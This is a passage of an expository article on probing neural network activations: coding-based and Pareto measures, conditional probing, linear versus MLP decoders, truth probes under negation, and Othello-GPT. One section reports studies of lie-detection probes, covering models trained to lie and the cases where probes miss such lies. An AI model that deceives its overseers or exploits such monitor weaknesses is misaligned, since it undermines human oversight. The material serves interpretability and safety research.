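Here $\alpha$ is a probability distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand, $\beta$ is the distribution after training, and $\ell(w)$ is the number of bits needed to encode all the labels, calculated as in step 3, when the probe has weights $w$. The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the probe, and the second is the average number needed to encode the labels given the probe. A weight that needs little precision takes few bits.

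Hewitt's boxes show what the measure does. Suppose that Alice wants to send the value of the first variable in the solutions to 1,000 formulas, and that the values are as unpredictable as coin tosses to anyone who can't solve the formulas. With the unk box, the first label costs 1 bit and reveals the code, so the other 999 cost nothing. With the id box, each new serial number is useless to Bob, and the total is 1,000 bits. (The gold box costs 1 bit too, or nothing if Alice and Bob agreed beforehand that 1 means true.)

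Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment using an MLP with two hidden layers. In ELMo, layer 0 represents each word without its context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Online code, real / control (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the MLP probe was more accurate on random labels than on grammar, but it needed a much longer code for the random labels. Voita and Titov tried ten versions of the probe on that layer. Eight were more accurate on the random labels, but all ten had a shorter description length for grammar.

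They also compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above layer 0. In a similar part-of-speech task, probes on layer 1 reached 97.8% accuracy for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one. The online codes were 192,000 bits for the trained network, 294,000 for the random one, and 462,000 for layer 0. The random network made parts of speech much easier to predict than the word alone did, presumably because it mixes in information about neighboring words. Under Hewitt's definition, the random network knows some grammar if the researcher chooses the single word as the baseline, but it may know none if the baseline is the whole sentence.

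Description length combines the bits needed to describe the probe with the bits needed to correct its remaining errors. To separate them, Voita and Titov subtract the final probe's loss on the data from the online code and treat the difference as the bits needed to describe the probe. This closely resembles the quick estimate of epiplexity that Finzi and colleagues suggest, which is the area under the loss curve above the final loss. Researchers can also combine description length with control tasks, as *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) does for a forecasting network. A good probe should shorten the code for the real labels but not for random ones.

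### Curves of accuracy against complexity

A single total can hide the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pareto Probing* that neither makes sense as the only goal. Pursuing accuracy alone leads to the unrestricted decoder, which teaches a researcher nothing about the network. A researcher who cares only about simplicity will prefer a one-hot encoding, a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the word, because a very simple probe can do little more than identify the word and a one-hot encoding makes that as easy as possible.

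They therefore train many probes on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form a curve, and the area under it, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarizes how well the representation does across all levels of complexity. For linear probes, one of their measures of complexity is the nuclear norm of the weight matrix,

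$$\|W\|_* = \sum_i \sigma_i(W),$$

where the singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how strongly $W$ stretches its input in different directions. For MLPs, they shuffle the training labels and see how many the probe can memorize.

When linear probes were used to predict parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot encodings and fastText, which both ignore context, did better than BERT at every level of probe complexity. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the task. In English, looking up each word in a table made from the training data gets 86% of parts of speech right. They recommend dependency parsing, where the probe must work out how all the words in a sentence depend on one another. On that task the hypervolume in English was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot encodings. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi it was slightly behind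 fastText, at 0.25 against 0.27.

Choosing tasks according to whether BERT wins would be circular. But the lookup table gives an independent reason to distrust the easier task, because a probe can score 86% on it from the word alone, so its accuracy reveals little about the network's use of context.

### Baselines and conditional probing

The most direct way to find out what a network adds is to subtract the baseline's score. If $R$ is the representation, $B$ is the baseline and $\mathrm{Perf}$ is the probe's performance, the result is

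$$\mathrm{Perf}(R) - \mathrm{Perf}(B).$$

Hewitt shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that a representation gives a word's part of speech only when it isn't the word's usual one, and is otherwise a list of zeros. The baseline is the word without its context. "Musicians record a record" is a sentence of the kind Hewitt has in mind. If "record" is usually a noun, and a list of zeros counts as no answer, the probes do as follows:

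| Word | Correct answer | Baseline alone | Representation alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musicians | noun | noun | none | noun |
| record | verb | noun | verb | verb |
| a | determiner | determiner | none | determiner |
| record | noun | noun | none | noun |
| Score | | 75% | 25% | 100% |

Subtraction gives $25 - 75 = -50$ points, as though the representation were worse than useless. But it supplies exactly what the baseline lacks. Hewitt and colleagues therefore propose conditional probing, which gives one probe both sources and the other only the baseline:

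$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; R]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}]).$$

The zeros fill the place of the missing representation, so that both probes have inputs of the same size. The result in the example is $100 - 75 = +25$ points. If performance is measured by loss in bits, conditional probing estimates conditional usable information,

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \,|\, B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|B, R).$$

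Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to test whether word identity explains the difference between ELMo's layers. With linear probes and layer 0 as the baseline, subtraction gave 0.20 bits about parts of speech for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the gap came from information that the word alone supplied. In RoBERTa, a deeper language model, information about parts of speech appeared to fade in later layers when measured by subtraction. Conditional probing showed that the information that fades is mostly what was available from the word, and that information that depends on context lasts much longer.

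Conditional probing can credit a representation with the decoder's work. Suppose the baseline is the bit $a$, the representation is the bit $b$, and the property is their XOR. Neither bit alone helps predict the property, so subtraction gives zero. Conditional probing with an MLP gives the representation a full bit, because the probe can combine $b$ with $a$. But the decoder does the combining, so it seems too generous to say that $b$ alone encodes the property. A linear probe can't compute the XOR and gives zero. We therefore still need to limit the decoder when we condition on a baseline. This is true even if the baseline is the whole input, because what the earlier XOR layer adds to its input still depends on whether the probes are linear or MLPs.

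Studies of current models often find that activations add little to a good baseline. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes were at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt at predicting whether a model would answer correctly. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of when physics shortcuts sway language models, adding activations to a combination of other predictors raised the score from 0.705 to 0.772, where 0.5 is chance, but the 95% interval for the gain just included zero.

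In other cases, probes have a larger advantage over text classifiers. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict what capabilities a request calls for, and tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for the stronger text classifiers. *Why2Speak* (2026) predicted whether a model would decide to intervene. Activations from before the model reasoned predicted this only modestly better than the words of the prompt did, while activations from after it reasoned predicted it much better. But the reasoning is also text, so a classifier that reads both the prompt and the reasoning would be a fairer baseline for the later activations.

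Any such gain depends on the chosen baseline. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) compares activations with two encodings of a story's text and notes that better results from the activations don't show that the text lacks the information. A better encoding of the text might do as well as the activations.

### Labeled examples as a further limit

A probe learns its task from labeled examples, so training it on fewer examples limits what it can contribute. Hewitt and Liang found that training on 10% or 1% of the sentences made probes for parts of speech more selective, because a probe needs fewer examples to learn the rules of grammar than to memorize random labels. The same restriction substantially reduced accuracy on the real labels for the harder task of finding which word another depends on.

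Xu and colleagues prove how far an estimate of usable information can be wrong with $N$ examples. If every log-probability that the decoders assign lies between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

$$\big|I_{\mathcal{V}} - \hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}\big| \le 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{G}_{\mathcal{V}}) + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

$\hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the estimate from $N$ examples, with decoders fitted to those examples. $\mathcal{G}_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the set of log-probability functions that the decoder family provides, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is its Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit noise on $N$ examples. The bound is therefore looser for families that fit noise better, which is the ability that control tasks test for.

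The guarantee is weak at ordinary sample sizes. Suppose the decoders never give any answer a probability below 1/32, so $B = 5$ bits. With $\delta = 0.025$ and 10,000 examples, the last term alone is about 0.27 bits. The gap between ELMo's layers was only 0.04 bits, and reducing the last term to 0.02 bits would take about 1.8 million examples. This is a worst-case bound and typical errors are smaller, but it shows why detecting small differences between layers takes a lot of data.

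Hewitt and colleagues want to know how well the best decoder in a family does, so they treat a shortage of examples as a source of error, while Voita and Titov count the number of examples needed as part of what they measure. The unk and id boxes support Voita and Titov's approach, since a single label is enough to decode one and no number of labels helps with new outputs of the other. But a probe may need many examples even when the network has finished computing a property, because the property can be hard to find among thousands of activations. A short code is therefore better evidence that the network computed the property than a long code is that it didn't.

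### Whether a better decoder changes what the network knows

All these ways of measuring the decoder's share require a unit of complexity, and the choice of unit affects the result. Suppose one network stores the XOR of two bits in a single activation, and a second network stores it the same way at a thousandth of the scale. A linear decoder can compensate with a weight a thousand times larger. Linear usable information is the same for both networks, and so is the rank of the decoder's weight matrix, a common measure of a probe's complexity. But the nuclear norm of that matrix is a thousand times larger for the second network. By that measure, the second network's decoder does far more work, which is implausible when the networks differ only in scale.

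Description length has the same problem, because it depends on what Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand. *Pareto Probing*, by Pimentel and colleagues, points out that someone could choose the distribution $\alpha$ to give a favorite probe a short description. The theory of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data, offers a partial answer. Finzi and colleagues recall the standard result that changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. The constant matters little for enormous datasets, but it may be larger than the difference between two layers. Voita and Titov's experiments give better practical support, since their two codes mostly agree and their results are stable across ten probe settings. However, all ten were MLPs with one or two hidden layers, so the experiments don't show that very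 different decoders would agree.

Hewitt also raises the objection that if a network knows whatever we can easily extract from it, it seems to know more when someone invents a better extraction method, even though the network hasn't changed. One of Hewitt's replies is to accept this. The other is that the better method was possible all along, so the network already had the knowledge, and each successful method gives a lower bound on what the network knows.

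The second reply is right that a successful probe can show that information is extractable, while a failed one shows little. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a negative result from a linear probe as weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that a linear decoder can't find the property at the chosen point in the network. But what a lower bound measures depends on which decoders are allowed. If any possible decoder is allowed, the quantity is mutual information, and the id box counts as knowing the solution to every formula. A bound on what a limited family could extract requires specifying the family, which the reply doesn't do.

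The reply also fits poorly with the definition it defends. How much a system makes easier is the difference between how well decoding works with the system and without it, and a better method can improve both. For example, when a researcher who had only linear decoders discovers MLPs, the XOR layer's contribution falls from 1 bit to zero. The 1 bit was correct for linear decoders, but it wasn't a lower bound on the layer's contribution for the best available decoder.

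The same could happen to Hewitt's boxes and Aaronson's primes. If someone found a fast algorithm for satisfiability, the gold box would print exactly what it prints now, but solutions would be only slightly easier to get with the box than without it. A conjecture by Harald Cramér implies that the gap between consecutive primes of $n$ digits is never more than about $n^2$. Aaronson notes that if this were proved, "the first prime larger than $p$" would count as a known prime by his criterion, because checking one number after another would be a provably fast way to find it. A box that printed the digits of that prime would then lose most of its advantage.

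Hewitt could answer that knowledge is always relative to a stated decoder family and baseline, and that neither changes when someone makes a discovery. That makes the definition consistent, but it leaves no basis in the definition for choosing the family. The network's behavior doesn't provide one either, because Hewitt sets aside whether the network uses what it makes easy to predict.

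## The case for linear decoders

Many researchers allow only linear decoders, for good reasons. As the XOR example showed, a linear probe adds little computation. Its failures are also easier to interpret than an MLP's. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that fitting a linear classifier is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

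The best reason to choose a linear decoder is that most networks use one themselves. A network that classifies images or predicts words usually ends by computing $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$ from its last activations $h$, which is the formula for a linear probe. A linear probe on those activations therefore tests whether a property is in a format that the network's own output step could use.

Linear probes also often succeed. Lee and colleagues list studies that found linear representations of movie-review sentiment, political perspective, and the latitude and longitude of places, along with exceptions such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Some of the successes are less precise than they sound. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave three language models addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits and trained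 linear probes to predict the logarithm of each number. The predictions correlated closely with the true values at every layer, and MLP probes had no clear advantage. But if the numbers of each length are evenly spread, a probe that detected only the number of digits would explain about 99% of the variance. At every layer, fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the number. The evidence for a linear code is therefore strong for rough size and weaker for exact value.

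### How linear separability changes with depth

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes as a general tool for examining the inside of neural networks. In their view, a network's layers put information into a form that its final linear classifier can use, much as displaying an image file's digits as a photograph lets a person spot the lion in it.

Alain and Bengio studied ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and trained a linear probe to predict the category after each of its 16 blocks of layers. The error fell at almost every block, from 94% after the first to 31% after the last. However, the later probes had more numbers to work with, which complicates the comparison. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio reduced each channel, one of the feature maps that a layer computes, to a single number, and later blocks have more channels.

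| Blocks | Numbers given to each probe | Error after first block of group | Error after last block of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| 4–7 | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

Of the 63-point drop, 53 points occur within the groups, where the number of channels stays the same, so the extra channels can't be the main explanation.

Alain and Bengio attribute the pattern to the training loss, which pushes the last layer's activations to be linearly separable. They consider any separability in earlier layers a by-product. Some of it arises even without training. On images of handwritten digits, they found that the layers of an untrained network cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A linear probe therefore needs an untrained baseline as much as an MLP probe does.

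The steady improvement in ResNet-50 also concerns the categories that the network had learned to output. Other properties can become easier to decode linearly and then harder. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, gave models a written account of a viewer who turns left and right in a room, and asked what the viewer would see at the end. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, linear probes for the direction the viewer was facing improved over roughly the first 20 layers and got worse over the last eight. The last layer needs only the answer in linear form, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the later layers move on from working out the orientation to choosing that answer.

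### An architectural explanation

Alain and Bengio's explanation concerns training. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue instead that the architecture of transformers makes linear structure necessary. A transformer keeps a list of activations at each token's position, called the residual stream. Saurez and colleagues make four assumptions:

- Each layer changes the residual stream only by adding to it.
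- Some components read the stream linearly. One is the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ that turns the last activations into a score for every possible next token. Another is the part of attention that copies content from one position to another.
- The same weights apply at every position.
- The scores for the next token are a linear function of the final activations.

They then define a communicable property. Let a context $c$ be a text and a position in it, let $h(c)$ be the activations there, and let $f(c)$ be the property's value. The property is communicable if different contexts can share a value, and if there are weights $\phi$ and a function $g$ such that

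$$\phi^\top W_U\, h(c) = g(f(c)) \quad \text{for every context } c.$$

(The function $g$ has to give different values different numbers, because otherwise setting everything to zero would satisfy the equation.)

To prove this, let $w = W_U^\top \phi$, so the left side becomes $w^\top h(c)$. If two contexts have the same value, then $w^\top\big(h(c_1) - h(c_2)\big) = 0$, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$. The property therefore has the same direction in every context, and a linear probe can read it along that direction.

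This is correct, but the definition assumes what a skeptic would dispute, that a linear function can read the property. Requiring the function to go through the unembedding adds little. In Llama-3.1-8B, the unembedding has about 128,000 rows and 4,096 columns. Unless those columns are linearly dependent, every probe direction $w$ equals $W_U^\top \phi$ for some $\phi$. Anything a linear probe can read exactly at the last layer then counts as communicable, even if it barely affects which token the model produces.

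Saurez and colleagues give a better reason to expect such properties, based on capacity. A network with 128,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions can't give every token a direction perpendicular to all the others. If "dog" and "cat" share attributes, and each context involves only a few attributes, the network can efficiently build both tokens' directions from shared ones, such as a direction for mammals. It then has to make the shared attributes linearly readable at the last layer.

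They also trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, a kind of clock arithmetic, with an MLP in place of the final linear readout. The network was right about 95% of the time, but a linear probe on the activations that the MLP received was right only about 20% of the time. In some runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded. The probe's low accuracy in the other runs supports the idea that linear readouts push networks toward linear structure. It also shows that a linear probe can be far too strict when the next component is nonlinear, since the MLP could use information that the probe missed.

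### Where the final-layer argument stops

Inside a transformer, much of what reads the activations is nonlinear. The argument from the final layer still has some reach, because each layer adds to the same stream. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, $h_L$ is the stream after the last layer, and $\Delta_k$ is what layer $k$ adds, the final scores are

$$W_U h_L = W_U h_\ell + \sum_{k > \ell} W_U \Delta_k.$$

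The first term is linear in the intermediate activations $h_\ell$, so they have a direct linear route to the output. Real models also rescale the stream before the unembedding, which the formula leaves out. This route favors the unembedding as the decoder, not just any trained linear probe. The other terms also depend on $h_\ell$, but through nonlinear layers.

Neuroscientists justify using linear decoders at intermediate stages of processing by comparing a linear classifier to a neuron. To a first approximation, a neuron weights its inputs by connection strength, adds them up, and fires if the total is high enough. A linear classifier does the same calculation. If it can identify an object's category from the activity in one brain area, a single neuron in the next area could in principle do so too. Linear decodability therefore approximates the information available to the next area without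 further processing. The approximation is rough, because a real neuron receives connections from only some of the cells that an experimenter records, and its branches can combine inputs nonlinearly before they reach the cell body.

The argument also applies fairly well to artificial networks. A unit in one of a transformer's MLP layers typically computes a weighted sum of the activations and applies a simple function such as ReLU, so it can extract roughly the same information as a linear probe. But a layer has thousands of units, and the network adds up their outputs. In the earlier XOR example, a weighted sum of two ReLU units recovered the XOR, which no single unit of that kind could do. A linear probe is therefore a reasonable model of one unit in the next layer but a poor model of the whole layer.

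Attention is nonlinear in a different way. It computes how much position $i$ draws on position $j$ from $h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_j$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices. This multiplies activations together, as the successful decoder in the deer example did. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem may not cover properties that work through this part of attention.

The linear readout at the end of a network therefore doesn't justify using only linear probes in the middle. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in intermediate layers, although the main theoretical results on it cover only the last layer, and they list the reason as an open problem. One clue comes from a study in their survey, which found linear relations between terms that often appear together in training text, such as countries and capitals, but not between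 terms that appear together less often, such as companies and their chief executives.

### How much a linear probe can fit

Linear probes can also be too generous, because they gain power as the number of activations grows. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labeling $N$ points with two labels a linear classifier can reproduce exactly. If the points have $d$ dimensions and the boundary goes through the origin, the number is

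$$C(N, d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k},$$

provided that the points are in general position, meaning that any $d$ of them are linearly independent.

In the XOR example, the two bits give four points and the offset counts as an extra dimension, so $N = 4$ and $d = 3$. By the formula, a linear probe can fit $2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14$ of the 16 possible labelings, all except XOR and its opposite. Adding the product $ab$ as a third activation makes $d = 4$, and a linear probe can then fit all 16.

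Dividing $C(N,d)$ by $2^N$ gives the share of labelings that a linear probe can fit. This share equals the probability of getting at most $d - 1$ heads in $N - 1$ tosses of a fair coin, which is exactly one half when $N = 2d$. A linear probe without an offset on the 4,096 activations of Llama-3.1-8B can therefore fit half of all labelings of 8,192 examples. The share drops abruptly around that point, from about 98% at 8,000 examples to about 1% at 8,400. The probe can fit every labeling of 4,096 or fewer examples.

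Many probing datasets are smaller than that. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell true statements about cities from false ones. They used only 1,116 training statements, so a linear probe could have fitted any assignment of labels, and a perfect training score would not have shown that it had learned anything about truth. They therefore tested the probes on 478 other statements, where a probe that had memorized its labels would do no better than chance. Such a test can detect memorization, but it can't detect that a probe has learned some other property that matches truth in both sets of statements.

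### Truth probes and negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on LLaMA 30B with true and false statements on six subjects and tested them on a seventh, scientific facts. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. On negated facts, such as a statement that the earth doesn't orbit the sun, accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts only to between 53% and 60%. These probes were neural networks with four layers, so using a larger decoder family than the linear one didn't prevent the failure.

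They also tested a method that needs no labels, which trains a probe to give confident and opposite answers to a statement and its negation. The probes learned to do this but were right only 50% to 57% of the time, and 50% is this method's lowest possible score. At two of the three layers, the probes had mostly learned to detect negation.

A truth probe can do worse than chance on sentences unlike those it was trained on. Suppose that the activations record whether the city and country in a sentence belong together, and whether the sentence contains the word "not". Truth is then the XOR of the two. For example, "Paris is in France" is true, and adding "not" makes it false. A probe trained only on sentences without "not" can get a perfect score on them by checking whether the places belong together, but it will then get every negated sentence wrong.

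Poulis and colleagues found this pattern in the early layers of Llama. They trained linear probes on affirmative statements about cities and scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is exactly reversed. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 but high in the middle layers. Apparently the network by then represented truth in a form that doesn't depend on the word "not".

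In 2024, *Truth is Universal* responded to the negation failure by separating a general truth direction from one that reverses under negation, and reported 94% accuracy on simple statements. Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between these directions depends on the layer. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which the earlier paper used, each explained about a third. In deeper layers, the general direction explained more than the reversing one.

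*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. The two sets of results fit this proposal, since Levinstein and Herrmann probed late layers of an older model, and in the newer model the problem had disappeared by the middle layers. But the probes and training statements also differed, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the model explains the difference in results.

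### Other changes of wording and task

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reexamines linear truth probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023. Probes trained on statements that one number is larger than another were right about only 7% of "smaller than" statements in a model with 13 billion parameters, and about 55% in one with 70 billion. Probes trained on both kinds of statement were 97% accurate in both models on a very different topic, translations from Spanish to English, where a classifier that saw only the wording was 49% accurate. This is good evidence that these models represent truth linearly in a way that extends beyond one topic, but whether a probe finds that representation depends on its training examples.

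Even a probe that extends to new topics can fail on harder tasks. Poulis and colleagues trained a linear probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country. Its AUROC was 0.57 on statements about five cities, while a probe trained on five-city statements reached 0.82. A linear probe could therefore read truth fairly well in the harder task, but not with the weights that worked in the easier one.

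In medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that linear truth probes largely kept working when the register changed, but failed under negation and on a different set of exam questions. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that several kinds of truth probes got worse under superficial changes in presentation, and concludes that the models' own representations of truth are brittle. But a probe can also fail because it learned the wrong property, even if the network represents the right one well.

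### Probes for lies and deception

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested that possibility by changing the training data while keeping the probes linear. They asked Llama 3.3 70B factual questions, first as an ordinary assistant and then as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The probes had to rank the true answers above the false ones. Since the prompt alone reveals which answers are false, von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers after the same character's prompt.

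In a third test, following instructions conflicted with telling the truth. The prompt gave a sum and asked for the answer in square brackets, but the correct answer was in round brackets and a wrong one was in square brackets. The table gives the AUROC of four of the probes.

| Training data for the linear probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
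| Answers to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Similar statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39 on the brackets test, so they usually ranked the obedient wrong answer as more truthful. The exception scored 0.956 there but ranked answers in reverse on other tests. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe, shown in the last row, on data they designed to separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score on brackets isn't surprising. Its score of 0.976 with the same prompt is more informative, because it shows that the truth of these answers was linearly readable even though the weaker probes had missed it.

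Requiring probes to be linear therefore doesn't settle which one to use. In 4,096 dimensions, many linear probes can give the same answers on a thousand statements and different answers on the next thousand. Better training data helps only with the confusions that someone has thought of. In another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the brackets test and two similar ones, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's prompt.

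Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) introduced that probe in *Did you lie?* and also tested probes on 13 models they had built that learned to lie through training. To check that each model held the belief it denied, they discarded any response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of that belief. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, for which chance is 0.5. For lies requested by a prompt, the median was 0.81 for the "Did you lie?" probe and 0.85 for an older type of deception probe. For lies learned through training, the medians were 0.65 and 0.52.

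Part of this loss came from the cutoff for calling an answer a lie, because the AUROC of both probes was still 0.75. A cutoff can also make a probe look better than it is. An earlier study reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms, but Cooney and colleagues found that the figure fell to 73.2% once they corrected how the study's code set the cutoff. In their own tests, they included small MLPs in the search for the best probes, so the poor results on trained lies aren't simply due to using only linear decoders.

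Deception may also not be a single property that a probe can find. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) reports that one universal linear probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. The instructions used to produce honest and deceptive training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance. The paper therefore recommends deciding which kind of deception matters before training a probe.

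## The case for nonlinear decoders

When a linear probe fails, the network may lack the property, or it may encode the property in a form that no weighted sum can read. The layers that follow are nonlinear, so they may be able to extract what the probe missed. If they can, it is too strict to treat a failed linear probe as proof that the network lacks the property.

Success with a larger decoder is harder to interpret. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained probes to predict cities' locations from two language models' activations for the cities' names. MLP probes consistently beat linear ones, with a larger gap for GPT-Neo than for DeBERTa-v2. The models might store locations in a curved form, or the MLPs might compute the locations from other facts in the activations, such as the country. The choice of labels could also contribute to the gap. If a network stored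 each city as a point on a globe, with three coordinates, a linear probe could read those coordinates perfectly but couldn't predict longitude exactly, because longitude jumps from 180° east to 180° west between neighboring places.

### Othello-GPT

Researchers have distinguished these possibilities most fully in a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played in each game, without the board or the rules. The network's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time,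 compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorization can't explain this, because a version trained on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives their error rates.

| Probe and network | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
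| Linear, untrained | 26.7% | 28.0% | 28.7% | 28.9% |
| Linear, trained | 21.9% | 20.6% | 22.2% | 23.1% |
| MLP, untrained | 25.5% | 25.8% | 26.2% | 26.4% |
| MLP, trained | 11.3% | 3.4% | 1.7% | 4.6% |

The MLP result is convincing because on an untrained network the MLP does barely better than a linear probe. The MLP therefore can't compute the board from the moves by itself, and training must be mostly responsible for making the board decodable. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

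The linear probe's error rates show that it learned very little about disc color, even on the trained network. A game starts with 4 discs and each move adds one, so over a full game about 34 of the 64 squares are filled on average, or 53%. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the color of every disc at random would be right for 47% + 26.5% = 73.5% of squares, an error rate of 26.5%. The linear probe had almost exactly this error rate on the first layer of the untrained network. Even random layers preserve information about which squares are filled, because the list of moves shows it directly. On the trained network, the linear probe's best error rate was only about 6 points lower.

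### Mine and yours

The explanation came from looking at individual units. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes a unit in layer 5 that seemed to respond on odd moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when the colors were reversed. This pattern depends on which disc belongs to the player about to move. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) therefore trained linear probes to label squares "mine", "yours" or "empty".

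| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| MLP | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The untrained baseline scored only about 35%, less than the 62% from guessing each square's most common state. It is therefore a poor guide to how much of the probe's 99.6% depends on training. Recognizing empty squares and guessing the rest scores 73.5%, which is a fairer comparison, and the probe beats it easily.

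Color depends on two facts, whose disc it is and whose turn it is:

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Color |
|---|---|---|
| Black | that player | black |
| Black | the opponent | white |
| White | that player | white |
| White | the opponent | black |

An Othello disc's color depends on whether it belongs to the player about to move and on which player that is. Changing either fact changes the color, so color is the XOR of the two, which a linear decoder can't compute even if it can read both facts perfectly. Nanda speculates that the MLP probe extracted the two facts and combined them. In support of this, a linear probe trained only on odd moves, when the same player is always about to move, reads color almost perfectly. It also works reasonably well on even moves if one reverses its answers.

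The MLP probe showed that color is easy to predict from the activations, but it was a mistake to infer that the network stores the board in a nonlinear form. The untrained baseline couldn't reveal this mistake, because it tests whether the probe computes most of the answer itself, and here the probe computed only the last step. Nanda reports that, before the answer was known, the researcher Chris Olah had predicted a linear representation underneath, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both Othello papers, had expected a truly nonlinear one.

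The verdict therefore depended on the labels as well as the decoder. A defender of linear probes can answer any failure by proposing better labels. But if every relabeling is allowed, the claim that networks represent things linearly becomes empty, because one could always use the value of a single activation as the label, and that value is a linear function of the activations. A defender of MLP probes can point out that they found the color before anyone had guessed the right labels, though their success didn't reveal which facts the network had stored. Nanda and colleagues doubt that there is always a correct answer about which labels are natural. If a network calculates gravity, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects, and one of its units holds that square, the unit could be described as a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared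 distance.

In Othello-GPT, other evidence favors "mine" and "yours", since some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. Interventions are less useful for choosing between the decoders, because edits based on either one worked. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc by adding one direction to the activations, then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.10 errors after this linear edit, 0.12 after a much more complex edit based on the MLP probe, and 2.72 with no edit.

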